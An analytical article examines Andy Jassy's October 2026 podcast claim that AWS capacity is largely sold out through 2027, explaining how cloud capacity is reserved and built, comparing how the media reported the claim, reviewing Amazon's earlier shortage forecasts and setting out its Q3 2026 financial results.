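# Andy Jassy's October 2026 statement that AWS capacity is sold out through 2027

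## How cloud capacity is built and sold in advance

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the division of Amazon that rents out computing over the internet, so customers do not have to buy and house their own servers. In 2006 it introduced a storage service and EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), which rents out servers. Andy Jassy built AWS and ran it until 2021, when he succeeded Jeff Bezos as Amazon's chief executive. On 23 October 2026 he said on a podcast that AWS had sold its capacity for 2026, most of 2027 and a good part of 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Much of that capacity did not yet exist when he spoke.

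Capacity here means computing that AWS can deliver to a customer. That takes a building, electricity, cooling, a network and servers, all in the same place at the same time. The industry measures large amounts of capacity in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Much of the new demand comes from AI, which runs on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Amazon's own Trainium. Customers need accelerators both to train models and to run the trained models to produce answers, which is called inference. They can rent the chips through EC2 and run a model themselves, or use Bedrock, a service in which AWS runs the model and charges for use.

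### Ways of buying

The simplest option in AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* is on demand. The customer starts a server (AWS calls it an instance, and it may be only part of a physical machine), pays by the second and stops at any time. The customer makes no commitment in advance, and AWS does not guarantee that a server will be available. Spot instances are cheaper, but they use machines that would otherwise be idle and suit only work that can be interrupted.

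A customer with steady needs can get a discount by committing for one or three years. Under a Savings Plan, the customer commits to spending a set amount per hour, but the plan does not reserve any servers. AWS directs customers who want that to Reserved Instances or Capacity Reservations in a specific Availability Zone, a group of data centers within one region.

A Capacity Reservation can start immediately, if AWS has the servers, or on a later date. According to AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations*, for a later start the customer chooses a date 5 to 120 days ahead and states how long it will keep the servers, which must be at least 14 days for most server types. AWS then takes up to about five days to assess the request, based on the size of the order, the length of the commitment, how early the customer asked, and its own supply forecast. AWS rejects the request if the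 forecast supply can't cover it.

AWS sells accelerator capacity for short fixed periods as Capacity Blocks. A customer picks a start date up to eight weeks away and cannot cancel, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Each block can last up to six months and hold at most 64 instances, or 512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*. A whole organisation can reserve at most 256 instances, or about 2,000 GPUs, for any one date. That is plenty for a start-up training a modest model but far too little for the largest AI laboratories, which want hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

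Those buyers negotiate multi-year agreements with AWS for large amounts of computing, and deliveries often begin long after signing. 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of the podcast, reports Jassy saying that customers generally sign for five years. Capacity under such a contract is called committed capacity because the customer has agreed to pay for it over a set period, whether or not the servers are in place yet.

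On the day the podcast came out, the latest start date a customer could request for an ordinary Capacity Reservation was 20 February 2027. A three-year reservation on an existing server would tie up that server through 2028. But if Jassy was also counting new capacity for late 2027 or 2028, AWS can only have sold it to buyers who negotiated for it.

### Why a provider can sell what it has not built

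Cloud providers sell capacity before it is built, much as property developers sell flats off plan. The contract specifies the kind and amount of computing and the date it is due. It need not name the machine or the building, so the provider can use any suitable data hall that is ready in time. The buyer gives up flexibility in return for a place in the queue, and the provider gets some assurance, before paying for a hall, that the hall will earn money.

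That assurance matters because AWS spends large sums early. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and network equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. He added that much of the 2026 spending would bring in revenue only in 2027 and 2028, and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of it. According to the letter, customers had also reserved a significant share of Trainium4, the next generation of Amazon's accelerator, about 18 months before its broad release.

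Amazon also commits in advance to its own suppliers. At the end of 2025 it had signed about $96 billion of leases of all kinds that had not yet begun, according to the note *COMMITMENTS AND CONTINGENCIES* in its accounts. So selling capacity early does not remove the provider's risk. The data center may open too late to fulfill the contract, or the customer may run out of money and perhaps leave the provider without a tenant.

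### From a field to a working data center

To build a data center, a developer first needs a site, permits and an agreement with the local electricity company, which has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. Often they cannot, and the electricity company must build new ones. The developer then constructs the building and installs the electrical and cooling equipment. Transformers lower the grid's high voltage, switchgear distributes the current and isolates faults, and batteries and generators supply power during an outage. Pumps and chillers carry away heat, because servers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat.

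The racks can go in only after this. A rack is a cabinet of servers that the supplier delivers and the operator powers as a unit. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and needs liquid cooling, so a hall designed for older, air-cooled servers may not be able to support it. Technicians then cable the racks to each other and to outside networks. The internal network matters a great deal for AI because thousands of accelerators may work on one calculation and wait for each other's results. Finally, engineers power up the hall in steps, test it under load and hand it over for customers to use.

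According to 虎嗅网, Jassy said the lead time is about two years for land, buildings and power, but only a few months for servers and network equipment. In a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*, a conversation with executives from Google Cloud and Cisco, the interviewer spoke of planning data centers four or five years in advance. These figures need not conflict, since a company can look for sites and apply for power well before it spends much money.

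The spread exists partly because manufacturers make the same server over and over, while a large transformer is closer to a made-to-order item. A power line crosses other people's land and needs permits, and the data center's owner can't make that process instant by spending more money.

Much of the work can happen at the same time, so the slowest part sets the opening date. Suppose a hall's grid connection takes 30 months, its building 20, its electrical equipment 24 and its servers 6, and testing takes 2 months once everything is in place. If all the orders go out on the first day, the hall opens after 32 months, 30 for the grid connection and 2 for testing. Getting the servers in three months instead of six would not change the opening date, but a four-month delay at the electricity company would push it to month 36.

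A sensible operator therefore orders the servers late, at around month 24 in this example, so that they arrive together with the power. This also saves money if demand weakens. *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, by 叶, reports Jassy's point on the podcast that a company will not buy the servers and network equipment if it turns out not to need to fill its data centers. The argument is sound for space that nobody has booked, but weaker for committed capacity, where AWS owes the customer working machines. Ordering late also carries a risk, because the grid connection may be delayed again after the order is placed, leaving the operator with expensive machines it cannot power.

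### Four measures, one example

Four financial terms recur in the evidence about AWS, and each refers to a different stage of this process. In a hypothetical example, a provider signs one customer in January of year 1. The customer will pay $10 million a year for five years, starting when the data hall opens in January of year 3.

*Backlog* is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. It rises by $50 million on the day the customer signs, although nothing has been built on the site yet.

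*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The provider spends $7 million on land and construction in year 1. In year 2 it spends another $7 million on construction and $21 million on servers.

*Run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The customer pays $2.5 million in the first quarter of year 3, so the run rate is four times that, or $10 million. In the same way, Amazon (2026) reported a run rate of $184 billion for AWS, based on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

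*Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Electricity, staff and repairs cost the invented provider $3 million a year, so operations bring in $7 million a year once the hall is open. Leaving out tax and interest, the contract looks like this, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Free cash flow | Run rate at year-end | Backlog at year-end |
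|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | −7 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 28 | 0 | −28 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | +7 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | +7 | 10 | 30 |

The provider recovers the cost of the servers in three years, about the period Jassy gave on the podcast, and the cost of the building by the end of year 7. By then the servers are near the end of the five to six years Jassy gives them in his letter, while the building has decades left.

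If the provider wins a second contract twice the size of the first and starts building another hall in year 3, it spends $14 million on construction that year. Its free cash flow is then minus $7 million instead of plus $7 million, even though the first contract is going exactly to plan. A fast-growing cloud business can burn cash for years this way, but a failing one can burn cash too, so negative free cash flow alone does not show whether a business is growing or failing.

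Backlog is also limited as a measure, because a large backlog is good evidence that customers have signed but no evidence that the provider can deliver on time. Under the accounting policy in its 2025 annual report, Amazon mostly counts AWS revenue when the customer uses the service, or spreads it evenly over the term if the customer has bought a fixed quantity. If the invented hall opens a year late, the backlog therefore stays at $50 million and the run rate at zero.

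### What "sold out" can mean

"Sold out" could mean that a cloud provider has no servers free today. An on-demand customer would then get the error message "InsufficientInstanceCapacity". AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* recommends waiting a few minutes, requesting fewer servers at a time, letting AWS choose the Availability Zone, or trying another type of server. These steps can help because this kind of shortage is local and can pass quickly. One type of server may run out in one place while others are idle nearby.

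"Sold out" could also mean that customers have contracted for all the capacity a provider plans to have in a given period. This can be true while machines sit unused, since a customer may pay for racks it has not yet found work for. It also depends on the plan. If the provider finds another site for 2027, the year is no longer sold out until somebody buys the added capacity. The plan may also leave out some capacity. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) distinguishes large committed capacity, which AWS has mostly sold, from a share that it holds back for on-demand EC2 and Bedrock. A small customer may therefore still get a server in a year that AWS describes as sold out.

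"Sold out" could also mean that customers want more than the provider can supply at the current price. Jassy described demand this way in July 2026, when he told analysts that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet all its demand that year (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Such a claim is harder to check from outside than a signed contract. Unmet demand produces no revenue, and customers who fear a shortage have good reason to ask for more than they need or to place the same request with several providers. Jassy's April letter mentions two large customers who each asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity in Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. AWS refused both requests. They show strong demand, but not how many processors the two companies would have used.

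A seller can usually end a shortage by charging more, and AWS prices Capacity Blocks according to supply and demand at the time of purchase. But 虎嗅网 reported that Jassy ruled out doing this to long-standing customers. He said on the podcast that AI laboratories would pay a great deal for more capacity, but that AWS would not squeeze older customers' resources or force up their prices to serve the laboratories. When a provider holds its prices down, some of the shortage will appear as waiting lists and refused requests instead of higher bills.

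## What Jassy said on the podcast

Jassy talked for about an hour on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. The hosts were Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the firm, and Erik Torenberg, a general partner. The episode is titled "Amazon CEO Andy Jassy on the $220 Billion AI Buildout". The $220 billion is Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026, which pays for warehouses as well as data centers.

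Jassy was asked how he could judge whether this spending, about $600 million a day, was too much, according to 虎嗅网. He first said that AWS's AI business had passed a run rate of $25 billion in the first three years of the generative AI boom, compared with about $60 million for the whole of AWS in its own first three years. (The comparison slightly favors the AI business, which started with all of AWS's customers, while AWS started from nothing.) He then said that even $220 billion would leave demand unmet, and went through what AWS had already sold.

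### The wording, year by year

The Information quoted Jassy as saying that 2026 "is obviously at this point sold out". This is the firmest of his three statements but the least informative, because he had already told analysts in July that Amazon would fall short of demand in 2026. Only ten weeks of the year remained, too little time to open any data hall that wasn't nearly finished.

Jassy said AWS capacity for 2027 was "largely sold out". He said AWS always leaves "a certain amount" for on-demand use, EC2 and Bedrock, but had "largely sold out all the big chunks". Collins (2026), in *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*, republished a Reuters report with the same wording for a Texas radio station.

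The claim about 2027 applies only to big chunks of capacity, presumably the orders that customers have to negotiate with AWS, and most but not all of those are gone. It is still the most important of the three statements. Buildings and power take about two years, so in October 2026 AWS could add little to its 2027 capacity except by renting halls that others had already built or nearly built. An AI laboratory seeking tens of thousands of accelerators for 2027 would probably have found little left at AWS that month.

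Jassy said only that "a good chunk" of 2028 capacity was sold out, which could mean a quarter of it or more than half. Total capacity for 2028 can also still grow, because a data center begun in late 2026 might open before the end of that year.

It is also unclear whether Jassy's 2028 figure counts all the capacity AWS will run that year or only what it will add. Suppose a provider enters 2028 with 10 GW, all under contracts that last beyond the end of the year, and adds another 5 GW during it. The provider could truthfully say it had sold two thirds of its 2028 capacity even if it had sold none of the new 5 GW. If it counted only the new capacity, the share would be zero. AWS's large customers generally sign for five years, so the choice of measure could greatly change what "a good chunk" means, and it affects the 2027 claim too.

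The share that AWS holds back is just as unclear. In The Information's quotation, Jassy mentions it straight after 2027, while 叶 puts it before all three years. The word "always" suggests that AWS does this every year, including 2026, but Jassy didn't say how much it keeps. On 29 October he told analysts that Bedrock could become as large as EC2 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If it does, and its customers keep paying by use, AWS will have to set aside more capacity for them, which it then can't sell to a laboratory in advance.

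### How the headlines differed

Several outlets kept Jassy's qualifiers in the story but dropped them from the headline. The Reuters report opens with "largely sold out through 2027", but the headline Collins ran omits "largely". 东方财富网's Chinese article *亚马逊CEO：公司云服务容量已售罄至2027年* (2026) describes capacity as "basically" sold out in the text but simply as sold out to 2027 in the headline.

*远期需求旺盛！亚马逊AWS今明年产能都已被抢空*, a second article by 叶, exaggerated Jassy's statement the most. According to its headline, customers had taken all of this year's and next year's capacity and nearly all of 2028's. Jassy did not say this about 2028, and the article itself quotes him correctly.

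The Information kept the word "largely" but stretched the period, with "Into 2028" in the headline and "through at least next year" in the opening sentence. "Into 2028" is defensible because AWS has sold some of that year's capacity, but a reader could easily think AWS has almost nothing left to sell until some date in 2028. Jassy's statement leaves open the possibility that much of that year's capacity is still for sale.

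EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026) erred in the other direction by tying the large blocks to 2026 in its headline. Jassy mentioned them when he was talking about 2027, and the article names the later years only in the line below the headline. InfoQ's headline was closest to what Jassy said because it included both "largely" and the on-demand reserve.

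The lost words matter most to small customers, who could wrongly conclude that AWS has no servers left for them.

### The barbell

Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell, with a lot of weight at each end and little in between. He had used the same image on Amazon's earnings call in July.

The AI laboratories and a few hugely popular applications are at one end. Jassy said on the July call that the laboratories were consuming "gobs and gobs of compute", as quoted by the venture capitalist Tunguz. Companies that use AI to save money on tasks such as answering customers, detecting fraud or handling routine paperwork are at the other end.

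The middle is the software that companies already run their businesses on, such as the systems that take orders, send bills and track stock. Most of it doesn't use AI models yet. Jassy said in July that companies were "still very early in using inference at scale" in these applications, according to 华尔街见闻's *为什么亚马逊说“2028年的需求令人震惊（striking）*. He nevertheless expected the middle to end up as "the largest absolute segment", as quoted by Tunguz.

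Jassy gave a period of five to seven years on the podcast, but the two Chinese accounts differ on what he expects by then. According to 叶, nearly all existing business applications will make heavy use of inference, while 虎嗅网 has him saying that a considerable number will, though perhaps not most. Both accounts are translations, so the difference may come from the translators, but it matters a lot for estimating how many data centers the middle will need. In July, Jassy also said he didn't know whether the middle would follow "the same wildly steep trajectory" as the laboratories.

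Jassy thinks the main obstacle is cost. Inference has become cheaper in recent years but is still "an order of magnitude too expensive" (a factor of ten), a phrase 叶 prints in English.

Jassy reasons that to put AI into an old program, a company must pay engineers to rewrite software that already works on ordinary processors, then pay more to run the new version on accelerators. For a hypothetical ordering system that handles a million requests a day, having a model read each request at one cent would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At a tenth of the price, it would cost $365,000 a year, and many more companies would find the rewrite worthwhile.

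Jassy presented Amazon's own chips as part of the solution and said that Trainium has 30 to 40% better price-performance than comparable hardware. If he meant 30 to 40% more computing for the same money, the cost of each answer falls by only 23 to 29%. The one-cent answer in the example would then cost a little over 0.7 cents, and Jassy wants it to cost 0.1 cents. The rest of the reduction would have to come from other sources, such as later generations of chips, smaller models or more efficient software.

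Cheaper inference would not necessarily end the shortage either. Each answer would need less computing, but if Jassy is right about the middle, companies would ask for far more answers.

If most business software has yet to adopt inference, it cannot be what filled AWS's capacity through 2027. AWS sold its big chunks of capacity before the middle of the barbell, which Jassy expects to be the largest segment, had really begun to buy. He takes this as a sign that demand has much more room to grow. A more cautious reading is that, until the middle segment buys more, AWS depends heavily on how much a few AI labs can keep spending.

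### Room to spend more

Jassy said that Amazon "could invest a lot more" and that this would not be a bad use of capital. Reuters linked the remark to the sold-out capacity for 2026. In 虎嗅网's edited version, the remark comes a little later, with a prediction that supplies will stay tight for several years.

Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, and Jassy attributed the increase to higher memory prices, according to Fortune (2026). So the extra $20 billion mostly covered price increases on parts Amazon was going to buy anyway, rather than additional capacity.

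Customer demand for the capacity does not by itself make it a good use of capital. Signed contracts show that AWS can fill its data centers at the agreed prices, but it could still lose money if those prices don't cover the cost of the buildings, chips and electricity over the life of the contracts.

### The promise to existing customers

According to 虎嗅网, the interviewer said that memory, chips and racks were all scarce, and asked Jassy whether he was ever tempted to take back capacity that older customers had rented for years and resell it to AI laboratories at a much higher price. Jassy responded by promising not to squeeze those customers.

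Jassy granted that this might make sense as pure financial arbitrage but said AWS would never do it. Some of these customers have run their businesses on AWS for ten or twenty years, he said, and squeezing them would undermine the foundation of the whole company. As evidence, he cited the pandemic, when AWS sent its technical staff to help customers use less and cut their bills. He said this slowed AWS's growth at the time but earned customers' trust.

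The example is relevant because it shows AWS giving up revenue to keep customers happy, but a provider with spare servers loses only that revenue. In a shortage, AWS also gives up what a laboratory would have paid for the same space and power, which may be far more.

Jassy's promise is clearer about computing that customers already use than about growth. In 虎嗅网's version, he describes AWS's job as helping older customers expand smoothly while finding additional capacity for AI, but doing both may not always be possible. According to EconoTimes, he described having to choose between high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators need, and the ordinary memory used in the rest of AWS's servers. If AWS put accelerators first when buying memory, existing customers could keep their current machines but would have fewer ordinary servers to expand onto.

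Customers with reserved capacity have a contract, while on-demand customers have only Jassy's word. InfoQ reported that engineers discussing his remarks described trouble getting ordinary EC2 servers on demand. That does not prove he broke the promise, because failing to get a new server is different from losing one already in use.

### What he left out

Jassy did not say how many gigawatts of capacity AWS had sold or expected to have. The only mention of gigawatts in 虎嗅网's account is OpenAI's commitment to buy several gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Jassy was more specific in his April letter to shareholders, where he wrote that Amazon added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025, according to TechRadar's *'AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity'*.

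He also gave no percentages. "Largely" could mean 75% or 95%. If AWS had 10 GW to sell for a year, 75% would leave 2.5 GW for other buyers and 95% would leave 0.5 GW. Amazon's backlog doesn't provide the percentage either because, as EconoTimes pointed out, it does not show how much capacity customers have booked for each year.

Jassy also did not define capacity. Most of the conversation was about AI, so "sold out" might refer only to accelerators or the data halls that AWS is building for AI. It could also cover ordinary computing, storage and other services, which still brought in most of AWS's revenue. Amazon's second-quarter figures put the run rate of AWS at $169 billion and that of its AI business at a little over $25 billion, or about 15% of the total.

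Finally, he did not say how much of the sold capacity was Nvidia GPUs and how much was Trainium. A lab that has written its software for Nvidia's chips can't quickly switch to Trainium, so AWS may run out of one type while it still has some of the other. The split would also show how much AWS depends on Nvidia to deliver the capacity it has promised. In his April letter, Jassy had said how much of each Trainium generation was sold.

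Without exact figures, an outsider cannot check Jassy's statement directly, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove "largely" wrong. Some of his reticence is understandable, because he was speaking in a long conversation and exact figures would help rivals and show customers how badly AWS needs their orders.

### The interests of speaker and host

Investors were uneasy about the cost of AI when Jassy spoke, six days before Amazon published its third-quarter results. Fortune reported that Amazon's free cash flow for the twelve months to June was negative $7.6 billion, down from $18.2 billion a year earlier. The spending looks much less risky if customers have already bought the capacity, so Jassy had good reason to stress how much AWS had sold.

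The statement could also help AWS sell capacity for 2028, because customers who hear that 2027 is nearly sold out have a reason to sign without waiting for a better offer. It is also easier to argue for new sites when the existing ones are full, and Jassy spent part of the interview defending data centers against local and political opposition. He compared their construction to that of America's interstate highways in the 1950s.

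These motives could have led Jassy to exaggerate only so much, because he runs a listed company and American securities law forbids him to mislead investors about something this important. Inventing sales would be dangerous, since auditors and customers can see the contracts, but choosing a generous word for an unstated quantity is much safer. It is therefore reasonable to believe that AWS had sold a great deal of capacity for 2027 and some for 2028, though how much is less certain.

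The hosts also had a stake in the subject. According to a16z, Torenberg invests for the firm and runs its marketing. In a notice from another episode, reproduced by VoiceRank, a16z says that it and its affiliates may hold investments in the companies discussed. The interviewers asked Jassy whether Amazon was spending too much, but in 虎嗅网's edited version neither follows up by asking how much capacity AWS had sold. As an investor in AI, a16z benefits when people believe that demand is strong, although the start-ups it backs have to rent computing and would suffer from a long shortage.

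## What Amazon had forecast before

By October 2026, Amazon's managers had spent about three years predicting when AWS would have enough capacity, and the shortage had repeatedly lasted longer than they forecast. Whether that should lower confidence in Jassy's latest statement depends on what they got wrong.

### A promise made in 2023

The oldest known forecast comes from Prasad Kalyanaraman, the executive in charge of building AWS's AI infrastructure. In a leaked recording, he recalled promising Jassy in 2023 that AWS's capacity shortage would end by 2027, according to *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, 龙's Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Amazon now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 too.

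ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so any estimate made in 2023 of how much computing AI would need in 2027 was largely a guess. But if land, buildings and power take about two years, AWS could have started extra data centers for 2027 as late as 2025. It will apparently still be short of capacity in 2027, so in 2025 it either still underestimated demand or could not get enough sites and electricity to meet it.

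### Relief in the second half of 2025

In February 2025, Jassy predicted that the constraints on AWS's capacity would "really start to relax in the second half of '25", according to CRN's *AWS Optimistic About Growth Despite Supply Chain, Power Constraints*. He told analysts that AWS, then growing 19% a year, could grow faster with more capacity. He blamed slow deliveries of other companies' chips and late design changes that left too few of the new servers working properly. Power and motherboards were also scarce, and Amazon's own Trainium2 chip had only just launched.

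In May, Jassy said the problems would "continue to get better as the year proceeds", as quoted in CRN Asia's *Amazon CEO*. AWS revenue growth had slipped to 17%, but he said customers were using new AI capacity as fast as AWS installed it, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q1 revenue up 17% as Amazon tops estimates*.

On 31 July 2025, Jassy no longer gave a date for the end of the shortage. He said AWS would need "several quarters" to resolve it, though he expected the situation to improve each quarter, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 2025 Earnings*. In February he had listed chips first among the causes, but now he called power "the single biggest constraint", as quoted by TipRanks. Power takes much longer to add than chips, so the shortage was unlikely to end by the end of 2025.

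The shortage was also a convenient explanation for AWS's slower growth at the time, because investors worry less about a company that lacks servers than about one that lacks customers. AWS was growing 18% a year, against 34% for Microsoft's Azure and 32% for Google Cloud, both of them smaller businesses. In *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS’ standing*, Del Rey (2025) reports that an analyst asked Jassy about the view on Wall Street that AWS was falling behind in AI. Jassy would not say directly whether growth would speed up in the second half.

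AWS's growth did speed up. Its run rate rose by $8 billion in the first half of 2025, from $115 billion to $123 billion, then by $19 billion in the second half and $27 billion in the first half of 2026. This is roughly what one would expect if a capacity shortage had been limiting growth and then eased. Stronger demand alone could also have produced the acceleration, but only if AWS had enough capacity to serve it. Jassy's February forecast therefore looks fairly accurate about supply, but it was a much worse guide to the shortage because customers' orders grew even faster.

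His public forecasts do not contradict the private promise. Constraints can start to relax in 2025 and end in 2027, and "several quarters" from July 2025 could easily run to the end of 2026. But an investor listening to the calls would probably have expected relief sooner.

### The April letter

In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that AWS still had "capacity constraints that yield unserved demand", even though growth had reached 24% in the last quarter of 2025. He expected AWS to double its total power capacity by the end of 2027, according to extracts Amazon published.

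The letter also went through Amazon's accelerators by generation:

- Trainium2 had "largely sold out".
- Trainium3, which had begun shipping only at the start of 2026, was "nearly fully-subscribed".
- Customers had already reserved "a significant chunk" of Trainium4.

At the time, Amazon rented these chips to customers through EC2 rather than selling them, so "sold out" meant that customers had booked the computing AWS planned to offer on them. Trainium4 was due for broad release only around October 2027, so most of its early use will fall in 2028. Some customers had therefore booked computing for 2028 at least six months before Jassy mentioned it on the podcast.

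GeekWire read the letter as a defense of Amazon's biggest bets and an appeal for patience from investors worried about the cost, so Jassy had reason to pick the most impressive examples. Trainium is also only part of what AWS rents out, and strong orders for a chip that Amazon prices below competing chips don't prove that Nvidia capacity or ordinary servers were just as scarce.

### From demand in July to sales in October

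On 30 July 2026 Jassy told analysts that he expected Amazon to fall short of demand in 2027 as well as in 2026. It was his first forecast in this series that the shortage would last another full year. He added that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking", as Millward reported.

Twelve weeks later, on the podcast, Jassy spoke of capacity already sold for the same three years, which is a different claim from his July statement that demand exceeds supply. Suppose a provider plans to have 10 GW in a given year, and customers ask for 14 GW but have signed for only 5 GW. Demand exceeds supply, but a new customer can still buy any of the remaining 5 GW by signing first. If customers have signed for 9 GW, the new customer is competing for the last 1 GW.

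October's statement was therefore stronger, and it added how much of each year's capacity customers had already contracted for. Jassy may have been disclosing sales that AWS had made throughout the year, rather than mostly in those twelve weeks. In his April letter, he had already mentioned customer commitments for a substantial portion of the 2026 spending, much of it on capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some of the contracts were recent, however, because AWS's backlog grew by $82 billion between the end of June and the end of September.

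Amazon's poor record of predicting when the shortage would end matters less for this statement, because Jassy could tell from the contracts how much capacity AWS had sold. The record is more relevant to whether AWS will have the capacity it sold for 2027 ready in time.

### Too many orders or too few buildings

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AWS out of the shortage by 2027 | Amazon expects to be short in 2027 |
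| February 2025 | Constraints start to relax in the second half of 2025 | Growth sped up, but the shortage continued |
| May 2025 | Capacity problems ease during 2025 | Same |
| July 2025 | "Several quarters" to resolve the shortage | Still unresolved five quarters later |
| April 2026 | Power capacity doubles by the end of 2027 | On pace in July 2026, not yet due |
| July 2026 | Demand exceeds capacity in 2026 and 2027 | 2026 sold out, 2027 still open |

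The repeated postponement could mean that customers ordered far more than Amazon had expected, or that Amazon forecast demand well enough but opened its data centers late. Late construction would be more worrying for customers who have bought capacity for 2027, because Amazon might not deliver what it has promised them.

The orders are the best evidence that demand exceeded the forecasts. AWS's backlog was $195 billion in mid-2025, after growing by only $6 billion in a quarter, which Bank of America described as "below peers" according to CRN's *What Amazon's Q2 Tells The Channel About AI, Cloud*. A year later it was $496 billion. Late construction can keep old contracts in the backlog for longer, but only new or enlarged contracts can increase it, so AWS must have signed at least $301 billion of them in those twelve months. A single commitment from OpenAI, which Jassy put at over $100 billion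 in his letter, was worth more than half of the mid-2025 backlog. Kalyanaraman probably could not have planned for that in 2023.

Amazon's spending also suggests that construction delays were not the only problem. Its capital expenditure was $128 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a plan to spend $200 billion that year, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. If they had been the only problem, Amazon would have had little reason to raise its spending by more than half, because it would have needed only to finish the data centers it had already planned.

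AWS has also been adding capacity quickly. The run rate of its AI business rose from just over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $25 billion in the second, which would have been very difficult without many more working accelerators. On 29 October Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast, D'Innocenzio reported. At that rate, AWS would install about 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year.

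Jassy had made much the same claim about customers in May 2025 and April 2026. If it is true, AWS has not been installing accelerators that nobody wants. But the claim covers only installed chips, so it excludes delayed data centers, which don't have any yet.

There is also evidence of delays. Jassy named power as the main constraint in 2025, and the leaked documents described Nvidia servers waiting in warehouses because the data centers meant for them lacked electricity. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* reports that Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, which may be another sign. Jassy attributed the plan to strong demand, but if Amazon had enough power and too few chips, it would presumably keep the chips for itself. Outside buyers supply their own buildings and electricity.

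However, Jassy said in July 2026 that AWS was still on pace to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027, according to Fortune. By his account, then, AWS did not fall behind that target between April and July. But he did not say whether AWS had missed earlier targets, and having the power capacity does not mean that the data centers are finished and filled with servers. To judge AWS's earlier planning, an outsider would need to compare the number of gigawatts it planned in 2023 to have by 2027 with the number it actually gets. If AWS reaches the planned figure and is still short of capacity, it underestimated demand.

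On the evidence so far, most of the forecasts failed because of unexpected orders, and AWS has not been able to catch up because new power supply arrives slowly. When a customer places an unexpectedly large order, AWS has to find another site and another grid connection, so even a project that runs on schedule will open too late for that customer.

The 2027 results should make it easier to tell the explanations apart. Doubling power capacity in two years requires growth of about 41% a year. Jassy expects AWS's sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to 鲍. Sales don't have to grow at exactly the same rate as power capacity, since newer chips may bring in more revenue per watt and prices can change, but his forecast seems to leave little room for delays in adding capacity.

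If sales growth in 2027 falls well short of 40% while the backlog keeps rising, the most likely cause would be late construction. If AWS meets the forecast and still turns customers away, it will have underestimated demand again. If sales growth and the backlog both slow, the more worrying possibility is that some customers wanted less computing than they had asked for, or could not pay for what they had agreed to buy.

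## What Amazon's accounts show

Six days after the podcast came out, Amazon published its results for July to September 2026. AWS sales were $46.0 billion, 39.3% more than a year earlier. AWS's operating income was $17.77 billion, up from $11.43 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Operating income is sales minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax, so AWS kept about 39 cents of every dollar its customers paid.

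The table compares these results with those of the second quarter, reported by Amazon (2026), and those of a year earlier, taken mainly from Amazon (2025) and MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The newest backlog and capital expenditure figures come from 鲍. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last two rows cover all of Amazon, including its shops and warehouses.

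| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS sales | 33.0 | 42.2 | 46.0 |
| AWS growth on a year earlier | 20% | 37% | 39% |
| AWS operating income | 11.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| AWS operating margin | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| AWS backlog at end of quarter | 200 | 496 | 578 |
| Capital expenditure | 34 | 53 | 76 |
| Free cash flow over twelve months | +14.8 | −7.6 | −42.4 |

AWS's annual growth sped up again, but its growth from one quarter to the next slowed. Sales were $37.6 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). They rose by $4.6 billion (12%) in the second quarter and by $3.8 billion (9%) in the third. Growth of 9% a quarter compounds to about 41% a year, which would just meet Jassy's forecast of more than 40% growth in 2027.

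A capacity shortage could explain a slower quarter, because a provider short of capacity can grow only as fast as it opens data halls, and halls open unevenly. Weaker demand could also explain it, but AWS's backlog grew by $82 billion in the same three months, or 1.8 times the quarter's sales. Customers were therefore signing contracts much faster than AWS was earning the revenue.

### Why the margin looks so good

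AWS's margin rose by about four percentage points in a year, even though Amazon was spending heavily on new data centers. A provider that can sell everything it installs should have a good margin. But capital expenditure also reduces profit gradually, because depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. If Amazon pays $100 for a server that will last five years, its cash falls by $100 at once, but its profit falls by only $20 in each of the five years.

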